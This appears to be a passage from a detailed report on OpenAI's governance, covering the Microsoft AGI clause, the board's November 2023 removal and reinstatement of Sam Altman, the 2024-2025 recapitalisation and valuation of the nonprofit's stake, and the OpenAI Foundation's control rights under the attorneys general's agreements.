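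The board could plausibly have used this power as a threat. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", and in an April 2022 email he worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. According to Holmes and colleagues, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, when AGI seemed remote, but became much more concerned as the models improved.

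The best evidence for this view is that Microsoft gave up exclusivity to remove the clause. A person familiar with its position told the Irish newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," and mentioned the fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. Exclusivity was valuable, as Amazon's $50 billion shows, and a company does not normally give up something valuable to remove a threat it considers empty. Microsoft received other things in the same deal, including an end to its revenue-share payments, so the exchange does not show how much removing the clause was worth to it.

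The board could use the threat of declaring AGI to bargain with Microsoft, but it probably could not have carried out the threat without endangering the lab, at least while Microsoft supplied its computing. By early 2026, OpenAI could buy computing from Amazon and others, which was making the clause easier to use at about the time OpenAI gave it up.

The nonprofit gave up a clause that was meant to keep one company from having exclusive access to AGI, and that let the nonprofit's directors decide when this protection applied. In exchange, OpenAI's business gained new sales channels and a limit on its payments to Microsoft. The nonprofit benefits from those as a shareholder, but so do the other shareholders, including Microsoft. Schizer also criticised the 2025 deal, which gave Microsoft rights after AGI that the original contracts had denied it. He told the court that OpenAI could have had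 more money if the board had done its job.

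## The board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023

On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Sam Altman, one of its founders, as chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. By 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

### Four votes out of six

The board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked for the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outsiders. The outsiders were one vote short of a majority, so they needed a founder's support to remove Altman, and Sutskever sided with them.

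The directors who removed Altman could not have done so at the start of the year, even with Sutskever's vote. The board then had nine members, and removing a member took five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd later resigned. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a time when "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". He recalled that several directors left in quick succession for different reasons, so the opportunity seems to have come by chance.

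| Date | Directors | Votes needed to remove one |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley, Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd | 5 of 9 |
| Before 16 November | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley | 4 of 6 |
| After the removal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley | 3 of 4 |
| After the settlement | Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers, D'Angelo | 2 of 3 |
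| From March 2024 | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | 4 of 7 |

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let a majority of the directors remove another director in writing, without notice. Dismissing the chief executive quietly was harder, because the board needed either every director's signature or a meeting, and the notice required for a meeting would have warned Altman.

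If these rules still applied in 2023, the four could have got around the problem by first removing Altman and Brockman as directors. The four would then have been the whole board, and their signatures would have been enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports that the four signed the dismissal unanimously, which fits this order but doesn't prove it.

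OpenAI (2023) announced that Brockman would be "stepping down" as chair but keeping his job. The announcement listed only the other four as directors, so he had lost his board seat as well. Fortune (2023) reported that he quit the company within hours.

### What the directors said they had not been told

The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. In a second statement, on Sunday 19 November, they wrote that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The directors gave no example in either statement. Altman testified that they had told him little more, according to Quartz (2026).

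Toner gave examples later, in a May 2024 podcast. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from social media, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The fund matters most for the board's control over conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules barred directors with a financial stake from certain votes, but the other directors could not enforce this if they did not know about the stake. Toner said that Altman had presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

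Sutskever set out his evidence in a 52-page memo to the three outside directors, probably at D'Angelo's request. He accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman. Most or all of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer.

One of the allegations concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that month. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth. Sutskever put the GPT-4 Turbo episode in his memo without speaking to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had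 gone through the review.

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, the former directors described an accumulation of incidents. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*), and said there was "no one single cause". McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and of reports that others at the company were copying Altman's dishonesty, according to Local News Matters.

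Murati is probably the most useful witness, because she criticised Altman and also worked to bring him back. She testified that he told different people opposite things and was not always candid with her. But she described her complaints as about management, and she now runs her own AI company.

### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman has never accepted that he was dishonest. Wang reports that he told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings". According to Piedmont Exedra, he would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and spoke of miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. DW reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so." *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he called the removal an "incredible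 betrayal" and responded to most of the specific accusations by asking to see the testimony or saying he was unaware of it.

In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its findings, which gave each side something:

- The board's statement of 17 November had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
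- The cause was a breakdown in trust, and not concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.
- The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not given Altman a chance to answer.
- They had acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI's new board cited the review when it expressed full confidence in Altman, but the last finding is weak support for him. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct far less serious than would require dismissal, so by WilmerHale's reasoning the old board could lawfully fire Altman even though the new one could keep him. Schizer testified that, on the facts Musk's lawyers put to him, Altman's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable.

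Although they seem at odds, the finding on product safety and the GPT-4 Turbo allegation are compatible if the directors cared more about whether Altman had told the truth about the model's review than about whether the model was dangerous.

The review has limits as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. OpenAI released only the summary, and according to *The New Yorker* there was no written report, so outsiders cannot tell which allegations WilmerHale thought were true.

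### Why the decision became too expensive to keep

The directors appointed Murati interim chief executive and said they would search for a permanent one. She had supplied much of the case against Altman, but the directors had not secured her public support. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve. Toner thought Murati's own backing would have done that, and said Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati instead tried to rehire Altman and Brockman.

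Over the weekend the directors looked for another chief executive, and two technology executives reportedly turned them down. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI. He said that he opposed the idea, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, but by then Altman was looking like the only one who could hold the company together.

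The staff also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a deal to buy shares, including some from employees, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's removal put the deal in doubt, so even an employee with no opinion of him could want him back, and the directors had no other buyer to offer. The sale went ahead after he returned. Nobody has shown how much of the staff's support came from loyalty to Altman rather than concern about the shares.

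On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, and it offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. This offer removed most of the risk that employees normally take when they threaten to resign. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's existing models, so the staff could have kept working on much the same technology.

The offer also weakened the directors' best reason for holding out. When executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that this could be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a charity's director, whose duty is to the charity's purpose and not to the survival of a subsidiary. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued there, outside the charity's control. The nonprofit would have kept its shares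 and its title to the early technology but had almost nobody left to develop it.

The staff letter came the same day. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported that more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed. The total soon reached about 745, or 97%, though Field puts it above 750. The signatories threatened to join Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and appointed two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd". InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that they also complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests.

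Altman knew about the letter before the board received it. In texts exchanged with Murati between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked whether it was time to send it. She answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. The revolt was therefore not entirely spontaneous, though the signatures may still have been sincere.

Murati was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. The other directors still had a majority without him, since D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held three of the four board seats. They could have kept Shear and refused every demand, but if everyone who signed had then left, the company would have had only about 25 people.

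### The settlement and the new board

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Summers, a former US treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

Although the board had dismissed Altman, he helped decide who would supervise him. Only the outgoing directors could formally elect Taylor and Summers, but in practice they needed candidates whom Altman and Microsoft would accept. Altman had texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it "doesn't work". Investors had reportedly drawn up their own list of possible directors that included Taylor.

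The old directors won some concessions. One of the four who had voted against Altman kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that all of them resign. The old directors also secured an investigation and kept Altman off the board, but both concessions lasted less than four months. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the investigation had ended, that Altman would return as a director, and that Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo had been elected to the board. Brockman did not regain his seat.

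Altman was now one of seven directors, so he formally had less power than before the crisis, when founders held half the seats. The new directors had much more experience running large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried that the board had lost safety expertise. The board strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline addressed a weakness, since Sutskever had feared a leak and sent his memo as a disappearing email.

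### Founder control or a badly prepared board?

One explanation of the reversal is that a founder's effective control outweighs a board's formal control. The directors won the only vote and never lost their legal power to keep Altman out, but they gave way because the staff and Microsoft supported him. On this view, better preparation would have made little difference.

The other explanation is that the directors handled the removal badly. Murati testified that it caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". His memo named several colleagues the directors might want to question, but he did not speak to those colleagues himself and did not recall discussing this with the other directors. He said this had taught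 him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

His criticism deserves some caution. He made it in answer to OpenAI's lawyer, while he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he was also criticising his own work, and WilmerHale reached much the same view of the process.

The order of events gives some support to both explanations. Brockman and three senior researchers quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so Altman had loyal followers from the start. The mass threat to quit came on Monday, after the board had spent a weekend without giving examples and had replaced its interim chief executive. Altman was still unsure of winning at about 2:30 that morning, when he texted Murati that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps".

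Murati's role is the best evidence that preparation mattered. If she had told the staff on Friday that she had reported many of the problems herself, the directors would have had a credible witness and a working chief executive. Many employees might still have sided with Altman, but probably fewer than the 97% who did.

The new board kept Altman after receiving WilmerHale's findings, and he was still chief executive when the former directors testified in 2026. This is only weak evidence for the first explanation, because two of the three directors who received the findings, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board through the settlement. The third, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman, so his later support for Altman counts for more.

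Altman's influence inside the company helps to explain why the directors acted in haste and prepared so badly. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". The directors had exactly four votes, so Altman needed to win over only one of them to stop the removal. A full inquiry would have meant questioning people who might tell him.

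The need for secrecy does not fully excuse the board, though. Murati already knew the allegations, so asking for her commitment would have revealed little. The directors could also have written two or three examples to publish on the Friday. These steps would probably have made the revolt smaller and given the board more time, but they would not have stopped Microsoft from offering the staff jobs.

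## The price of the nonprofit's interest, 2024 to 2025

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation, on terms that put the nonprofit's control at risk. The money depended on OpenAI changing its corporate structure and removing the cap on investors' profits within two years, according to a Reuters report cited by The News. Not for Private Gain quotes an OpenAI court filing saying that investors had also insisted on conditions that freed them from some funding commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

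### Trading control for shares

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI published its plan for a new public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" (OpenAI, 2024). The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI argued that investors putting in such large sums needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission. Not for Private Gain replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever this served the charity's purpose, but could not favour them at the expense of that purpose.

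The argument that the structure deterred investors is harder to dismiss. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of it. In a comment quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, disagreed that the cap was a real obstacle to raising money. But the pressure to restructure grew in March 2025, when OpenAI announced a further round that included $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank. That money also depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). Obsolete estimated that investors might have been able to reclaim $26.6 billion.

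The company accepted these terms while the nonprofit's board controlled it. The deadlines in the terms made refusal very expensive, so the nonprofit was selling under compulsion. Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general to find out whether the directors had formally approved the funding and what they had been told.

The first reported price for the nonprofit's interest was low. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, according to Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). That was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation, or 9% of the $340 billion at which it was reportedly raising money by January. For that stake, the nonprofit would have given up its control, its right to all profits above the caps, and a direct stake that Reuters had put at about 2% in 2023.

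### Musk's bid of $97.4 billion

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, more than three times the reported $30 billion. By then he owned a competing AI company, xAI. OpenAI's board rejected the offer the same month.

In a May letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers called the offer a "sham bid by a financially motivated competitor" and said it was meant to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising and restructuring. They also argued that the bid was irrelevant to the nonprofit's price because the nonprofit was keeping control. OpenAI could not have made the second argument in February, when it still planned for the nonprofit to give up control.

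A bid can help set a minimum price even if the charity rejects it. Suppose a charity's directors plan to transfer its building to a company they have ties to for $30 million, and a stranger offers $97 million. The directors may have a good reason to refuse, since the stranger might close the clinic inside. But if they then transfer the building for $30 million, a regulator will ask why the charity should accept $67 million less than somebody was willing to pay. The bid is only a lower limit, because the stranger might have gone higher and other buyers never got the chance to compete.

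A rival's bid is weaker evidence of what the assets are worth to anyone else, because a competitor might pay extra to get rid of OpenAI. Musk also risked little by naming a high figure if he expected OpenAI to refuse, and he stood to gain from a high figure. If regulators treated $97.4 billion as the minimum price, OpenAI's investors would have had to leave more of the company to the nonprofit, which would have made the restructuring harder. OpenAI's letter cites a report that Musk's lawyers had offered to drop the bid if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. This suggests that he cared at least as much about stopping the plan as about buying the nonprofit.

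I would still not ignore the amount Musk offered, and a regulator could have asked him for proof of financing. His bid covered roughly what the December plan would have taken from the nonprofit, both its control and its financial interest, so the $30 billion figure needed a very good explanation.

### Keeping control, losing the caps

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, credited civic leaders and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, claims more of the credit in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

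Musk may have contributed too. The *Financial Times* had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain points out that companies commonly use such powers to entrench their founders. If the report was right, the change that protected the charity's control would also have protected Altman's management from an outside buyer.

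The profit caps were going to disappear either way. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". He described the new plan as "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

Whether a deal is called a change of control matters because a seller of control can expect a premium. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders petitioned Bonta in April to have the charity's assets properly valued and given to independent charities. OpenAI's lawyers answered that such a valuation would assume a change of control that was not going to happen.

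But the nonprofit was still giving up the profits above the caps. Transformer explains that these were an asset of the nonprofit, so investors had to pay full market value for them. The nonprofit was also giving up some control. Not for Private Gain wrote in a follow-up letter that May that the new company's directors, unlike the old company's, would not have to put the mission ahead of investors.

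### The October 2025 split

In September Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, said the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. The consumer group Public Citizen asked both attorneys general to reject the plan, in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October, with this division of the ordinary shares:

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Value at $500 billion |
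|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | About 27% | About $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

The Foundation's $130 billion stake is calculated as 26% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. The stake is worth about 950 times the $137 million in cash donations that OpenAI says it received, and $32.6 billion more than Musk's bid.

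The comparison with Musk's bid makes the deal look slightly better than it was, because OpenAI's valuation rose a lot between February and October. At the $340 billion valuation reported around the time of the bid, 26% would have been worth $88.4 billion, which is less than Musk offered. But Musk also wanted control, whereas under the deal the Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

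### How the warrant works

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price has increased more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a share costs $10 today and the warrant lets the Foundation buy 30 million shares at a set price of $100 each. If the share price is $90 when the warrant expires, the Foundation gets nothing. If it is $150, the right to buy each share is worth $50, so the warrant is worth $1.5 billion, equal to 10 million shares. At $200, the warrant is worth $3 billion, or 15 million shares.

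A tenfold increase over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year, which is fast for a company already worth $500 billion but not absurd. Obsolete relays a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a valuation of $5 trillion, ten times $500 billion. However, the warrant depends on the share price, not the company's total value. If OpenAI increased its share count by a quarter, the company would have to be worth $6.25 trillion for the share price to rise tenfold.

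*Not for Private Gain* warns that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public, which could affect decisions about releasing models. I think the concern is reasonable, though the deadline is far enough away that one delayed model would rarely matter. The bigger problem may be that a warrant rewards gambling, because it gains from a huge success but loses nothing more once the share price is below the set level. The Foundation's ordinary shares partly offset this, because they would lose value in a disaster.

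### Dilution and the $167 billion

The Foundation's 26% stake shrinks whenever OpenAI issues new shares that the Foundation doesn't buy, but the stake keeps its dollar value if OpenAI sells those shares at a fair price. For example, if OpenAI were worth $500 billion and sold $100 billion of new shares on those terms, it would then be worth $600 billion. The Foundation's stake would fall to 21.7% but still be worth $130 billion.

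Dilution costs the Foundation money later, by giving it a smaller share of any growth. If the company doubled in value to $1.2 trillion, a 21.7% stake would be worth $260 billion, compared with $312 billion for an undiluted 26%. But the company might not have doubled without the new money.

Shares given to employees are different because they bring in no cash. If new staff shares made up 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation's stake would fall to 24.7%. At an unchanged company value of $500 billion, that stake would be worth $6.5 billion less. Whether the Foundation ends up worse off depends on how much value those employees add to the company. Neither kind of dilution takes away the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from its separate Class N shares.

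In its first tax filing since the restructuring, the Foundation reported holdings of about $167 billion as of 31 December 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The holdings consisted of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. The nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million.

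The rights are probably the warrant. A warrant can be worth billions long before the share price reaches the set level, because it might get there. But the warrant could also expire worthless in 2040, so this part of the total is much less certain than the equity. If the Foundation still owned 26%, the equity figure implies that the whole company was worth about $539 billion. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not for Private Gain (2026).

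### Was 26% enough?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is probably the harshest critic of the price. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he argues that before the recapitalisation the nonprofit held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his estimate that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

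Whether he is right depends mostly on how likely OpenAI was to become enormously profitable. Suppose investors' caps added up to $250 billion, roughly the figure an OpenAI witness gave for the partnership's original cap. If OpenAI eventually paid out $200 billion, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing under the caps and $52 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion under the caps and $260 billion with the stake. The nonprofit would have received the same amount either way if OpenAI paid out about $338 billion.

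This calculation leaves out the nonprofit's small direct stake, the warrant, dilution and the wait for the money. The true total of the caps was probably higher, since some rose every year and new investors would have had their own. If the caps totalled $1 trillion, the two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit at about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so outsiders can't do this calculation properly.

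Obsolete considers a far more extreme case, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion, based on the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the nonprofit, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Whether or not that valuation is realistic, the caps only matter if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors who fought to remove them presumably thought there was a real chance of that.

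Mowshowitz's figure may be too high for two reasons. It includes a premium for control, which he puts at 20% to 40% of the company, but the Foundation still appoints the directors, so it should be paid only for the control it lost. The comparison also assumes that OpenAI would have been just as successful with the caps in place. If investors would have withdrawn, the nonprofit would have kept a larger share of a smaller company. I find 26% hard to defend if one takes OpenAI's own talk about AGI seriously, but fairly easy otherwise.

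### What the attorneys general checked

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Her office wanted the nonprofit to have a fair financial stake and fair access to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's board had its own independent financial advisers, and OpenAI says the directors approved the terms unanimously. Those directors included Altman, who ran the company on the other side of the exchange but reportedly took no equity in it.

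Having an adviser who works for the regulator is an improvement on 2019, when the nonprofit itself obtained the only known appraisal. But Jennings's announcement doesn't give Moelis's valuation or explain how the bank priced the lost caps, the lost control or the warrant. She issued a statement of no objection, which sets a lower standard than a finding that the charity got the best available price.

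California's review relied more openly on OpenAI. In a memorandum of understanding signed on 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the deal, relying on information from OpenAI, including a representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The agreement holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts. That condition gives OpenAI a strong reason to be accurate, but it is not an independent valuation. Experts and advocates told CalMatters that details of the deal could revive worries about the misuse of charitable tax exemptions (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

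OpenAI also had some bargaining power over the state, because Bonta had to consider jobs and tax revenue as well as the price of the charity's assets. Obsolete cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed. Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The MOU's first clause commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, subject to the directors' legal duties.

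### Free access to the technology

The Foundation also received non-financial compensation. Under clause 13 of the MOU, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the services and resources it reasonably requires for its mission, free of charge. These include advanced research, intellectual property, AI models, technical tools and help from OpenAI Group's employees. If the two cannot agree on what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI Group cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent.

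As written, this right is strong. For example, if the Foundation wanted to use an unreleased model to search for new antibiotics and OpenAI Group objected that it needed the computing power for paying customers, the Foundation's board could insist, as long as the request was reasonable.

The main restriction is that access to research and intellectual property must be designed to "preserve the value" of that property. The Foundation could probably run a secret model for its own projects, but publishing the weights or passing them to a rival lab would destroy much of their commercial value. Clause 13 therefore gives the nonprofit something like a free licence for its own use, without restoring its old freedom to decide who gets the technology.

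The clause also depends on the Foundation making requests. Almost all of its directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be settling a dispute between two organisations they run. At the 2026 trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and "not a research organization", and a charity that mainly makes grants has little use for unreleased models.

The contract that puts clause 13 into effect is not public. In its September 2026 review, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause because it found no Foundation chief executive and no dedicated staff helping the Foundation oversee the company. This is thin evidence of a breach, because the Foundation may not have asked for any staff, which would be its directors' failure rather than OpenAI Group's.

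### Can money make up for lost control?

The signatories of the April 2025 Not for Private Gain letter, who included former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, thought that the whole argument about price missed the point. Their reasoning went like this:

1. The nonprofit's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the law requires it to use its assets for that purpose and not for charity in general.
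2. Control of a leading AI company is an unusually direct way to pursue that purpose.
3. No amount of money could buy the same influence elsewhere, because nobody is selling it.
4. Therefore, "no sale price" could leave the nonprofit as able to pursue its purpose as it was before.

They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

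They also argued that the December plan included no payment for control. The nonprofit already owned a valuable financial interest in the company, and the promised endowment was just the shares it would receive in exchange for that interest.

OpenAI answered that money and control both serve the mission. Its May 2025 letter promised "more immediate access to capital", which is a fair point, because the old profit rights might have paid nothing for decades. In 2024 the nonprofit gave away only $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI also argued that without conventional investment it would fall behind companies with no charitable mission, and control of a lab that has fallen behind is worth little.

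I think the letter was right about the December 2024 plan. Hospitals and schools are good causes, but they are not this charity's purpose, and the plan didn't explain how the money would influence the development of AGI. The claim that no price could be enough seems too strong, though. Obsolete suggested that a fully independent nonprofit could instead receive $150 billion and lobby for binding safeguards on every AI company. That might do more for the mission than control of one lab, particularly since the board found in November 2023 that it could not enforce its most important decision.

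That alternative requires independence, which the Foundation lacks. Most of its directors also run the company, and nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in the company's shares. These shares give the directors another reason to want OpenAI to grow, although nonprofit control was meant to ensure that somebody could say no to growth.

The Foundation's spending so far is also modest. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That October it committed $25 billion to its causes without setting a deadline, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant at least $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, granting the $25 billion would take 25 years. The pledge is about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake, while a private foundation would have to distribute about 5%, or $10 billion. A new grantmaker needs time to hire people and choose projects, and the Foundation hired its first full-time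 staff only in March 2026. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, most of the money will arrive after the time when it could have mattered most.

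## The OpenAI Foundation's board since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation kept control of OpenAI Group in the recapitalisation of October 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (MOU) sets out how this control works. OpenAI and the attorney general can end the MOU only if both consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained nearly the same terms before it agreed not to object to the deal.

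### Choosing the company's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N shares. As long as it holds them, only its board can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation's board can also remove them, but Not for Private Gain found a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders do so too, by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

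Other shareholders would find it hard to win a removal vote. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes the removal with its 26%, nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft, with about 27%, could therefore defeat it by not voting. If the vote succeeded, the Foundation would fill the vacancy. The provision could still worry individual directors, because a director who delayed a profitable model might lose their seat on the company's board. They would keep their seat on the Foundation's board, which shareholders don't elect.

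OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written consent for certain decisions. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to some of them.

| What OpenAI Group wants to do | Foundation's consent | Notice to the attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Change its mission | Required | 21 days |
| Sell material assets or the whole company | Required | 21 days if control changes |
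| Issue more Class N shares | Required | 21 days if this weakens the Foundation's rights |
| Create other shares that vote on directors | Required, with an exception for some Class B shares | 21 days if this weakens the Foundation's rights |
| Rewrite its charter or bylaws to the Foundation's disadvantage | Required | 21 days for material charter changes |
| Change its governance guidelines | Required | None |
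| Move its headquarters out of California | Not on the consent list | 21 days |

These terms stop OpenAI Group's managers and investors from changing the mission or selling the company on their own, but the Foundation's directors can still agree to either. The MOU also leaves it to the directors whether to give up the Class N shares. The attorney general has no veto but gets the 21 days to prepare, starting once the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and then go to court.

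Licences are probably the largest gap in the consent list. A perpetual exclusive licence over all of OpenAI's models might count as a sale of material assets, but a non-exclusive licence like the one Microsoft has held since April 2026 probably would not, and neither would a contract to buy chips or electricity, however large. Unless such a decision raises a safety or security issue, the Foundation can influence it only through its choice of directors.

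### Safety decisions

OpenAI Group's directors weigh shareholders' returns against the public benefit on most matters, but on safety and security the company's certificate of incorporation requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose delaying a model by two months would cost $3 billion in sales but give researchers time to fix a weakness that hackers could use. The directors could not treat the lost sales as a reason to release the model. They could still argue that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead, because that is an argument about the mission. The rule therefore still leaves the directors a lot of discretion.

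They also have discretion over when the rule applies, since OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security". Not for Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

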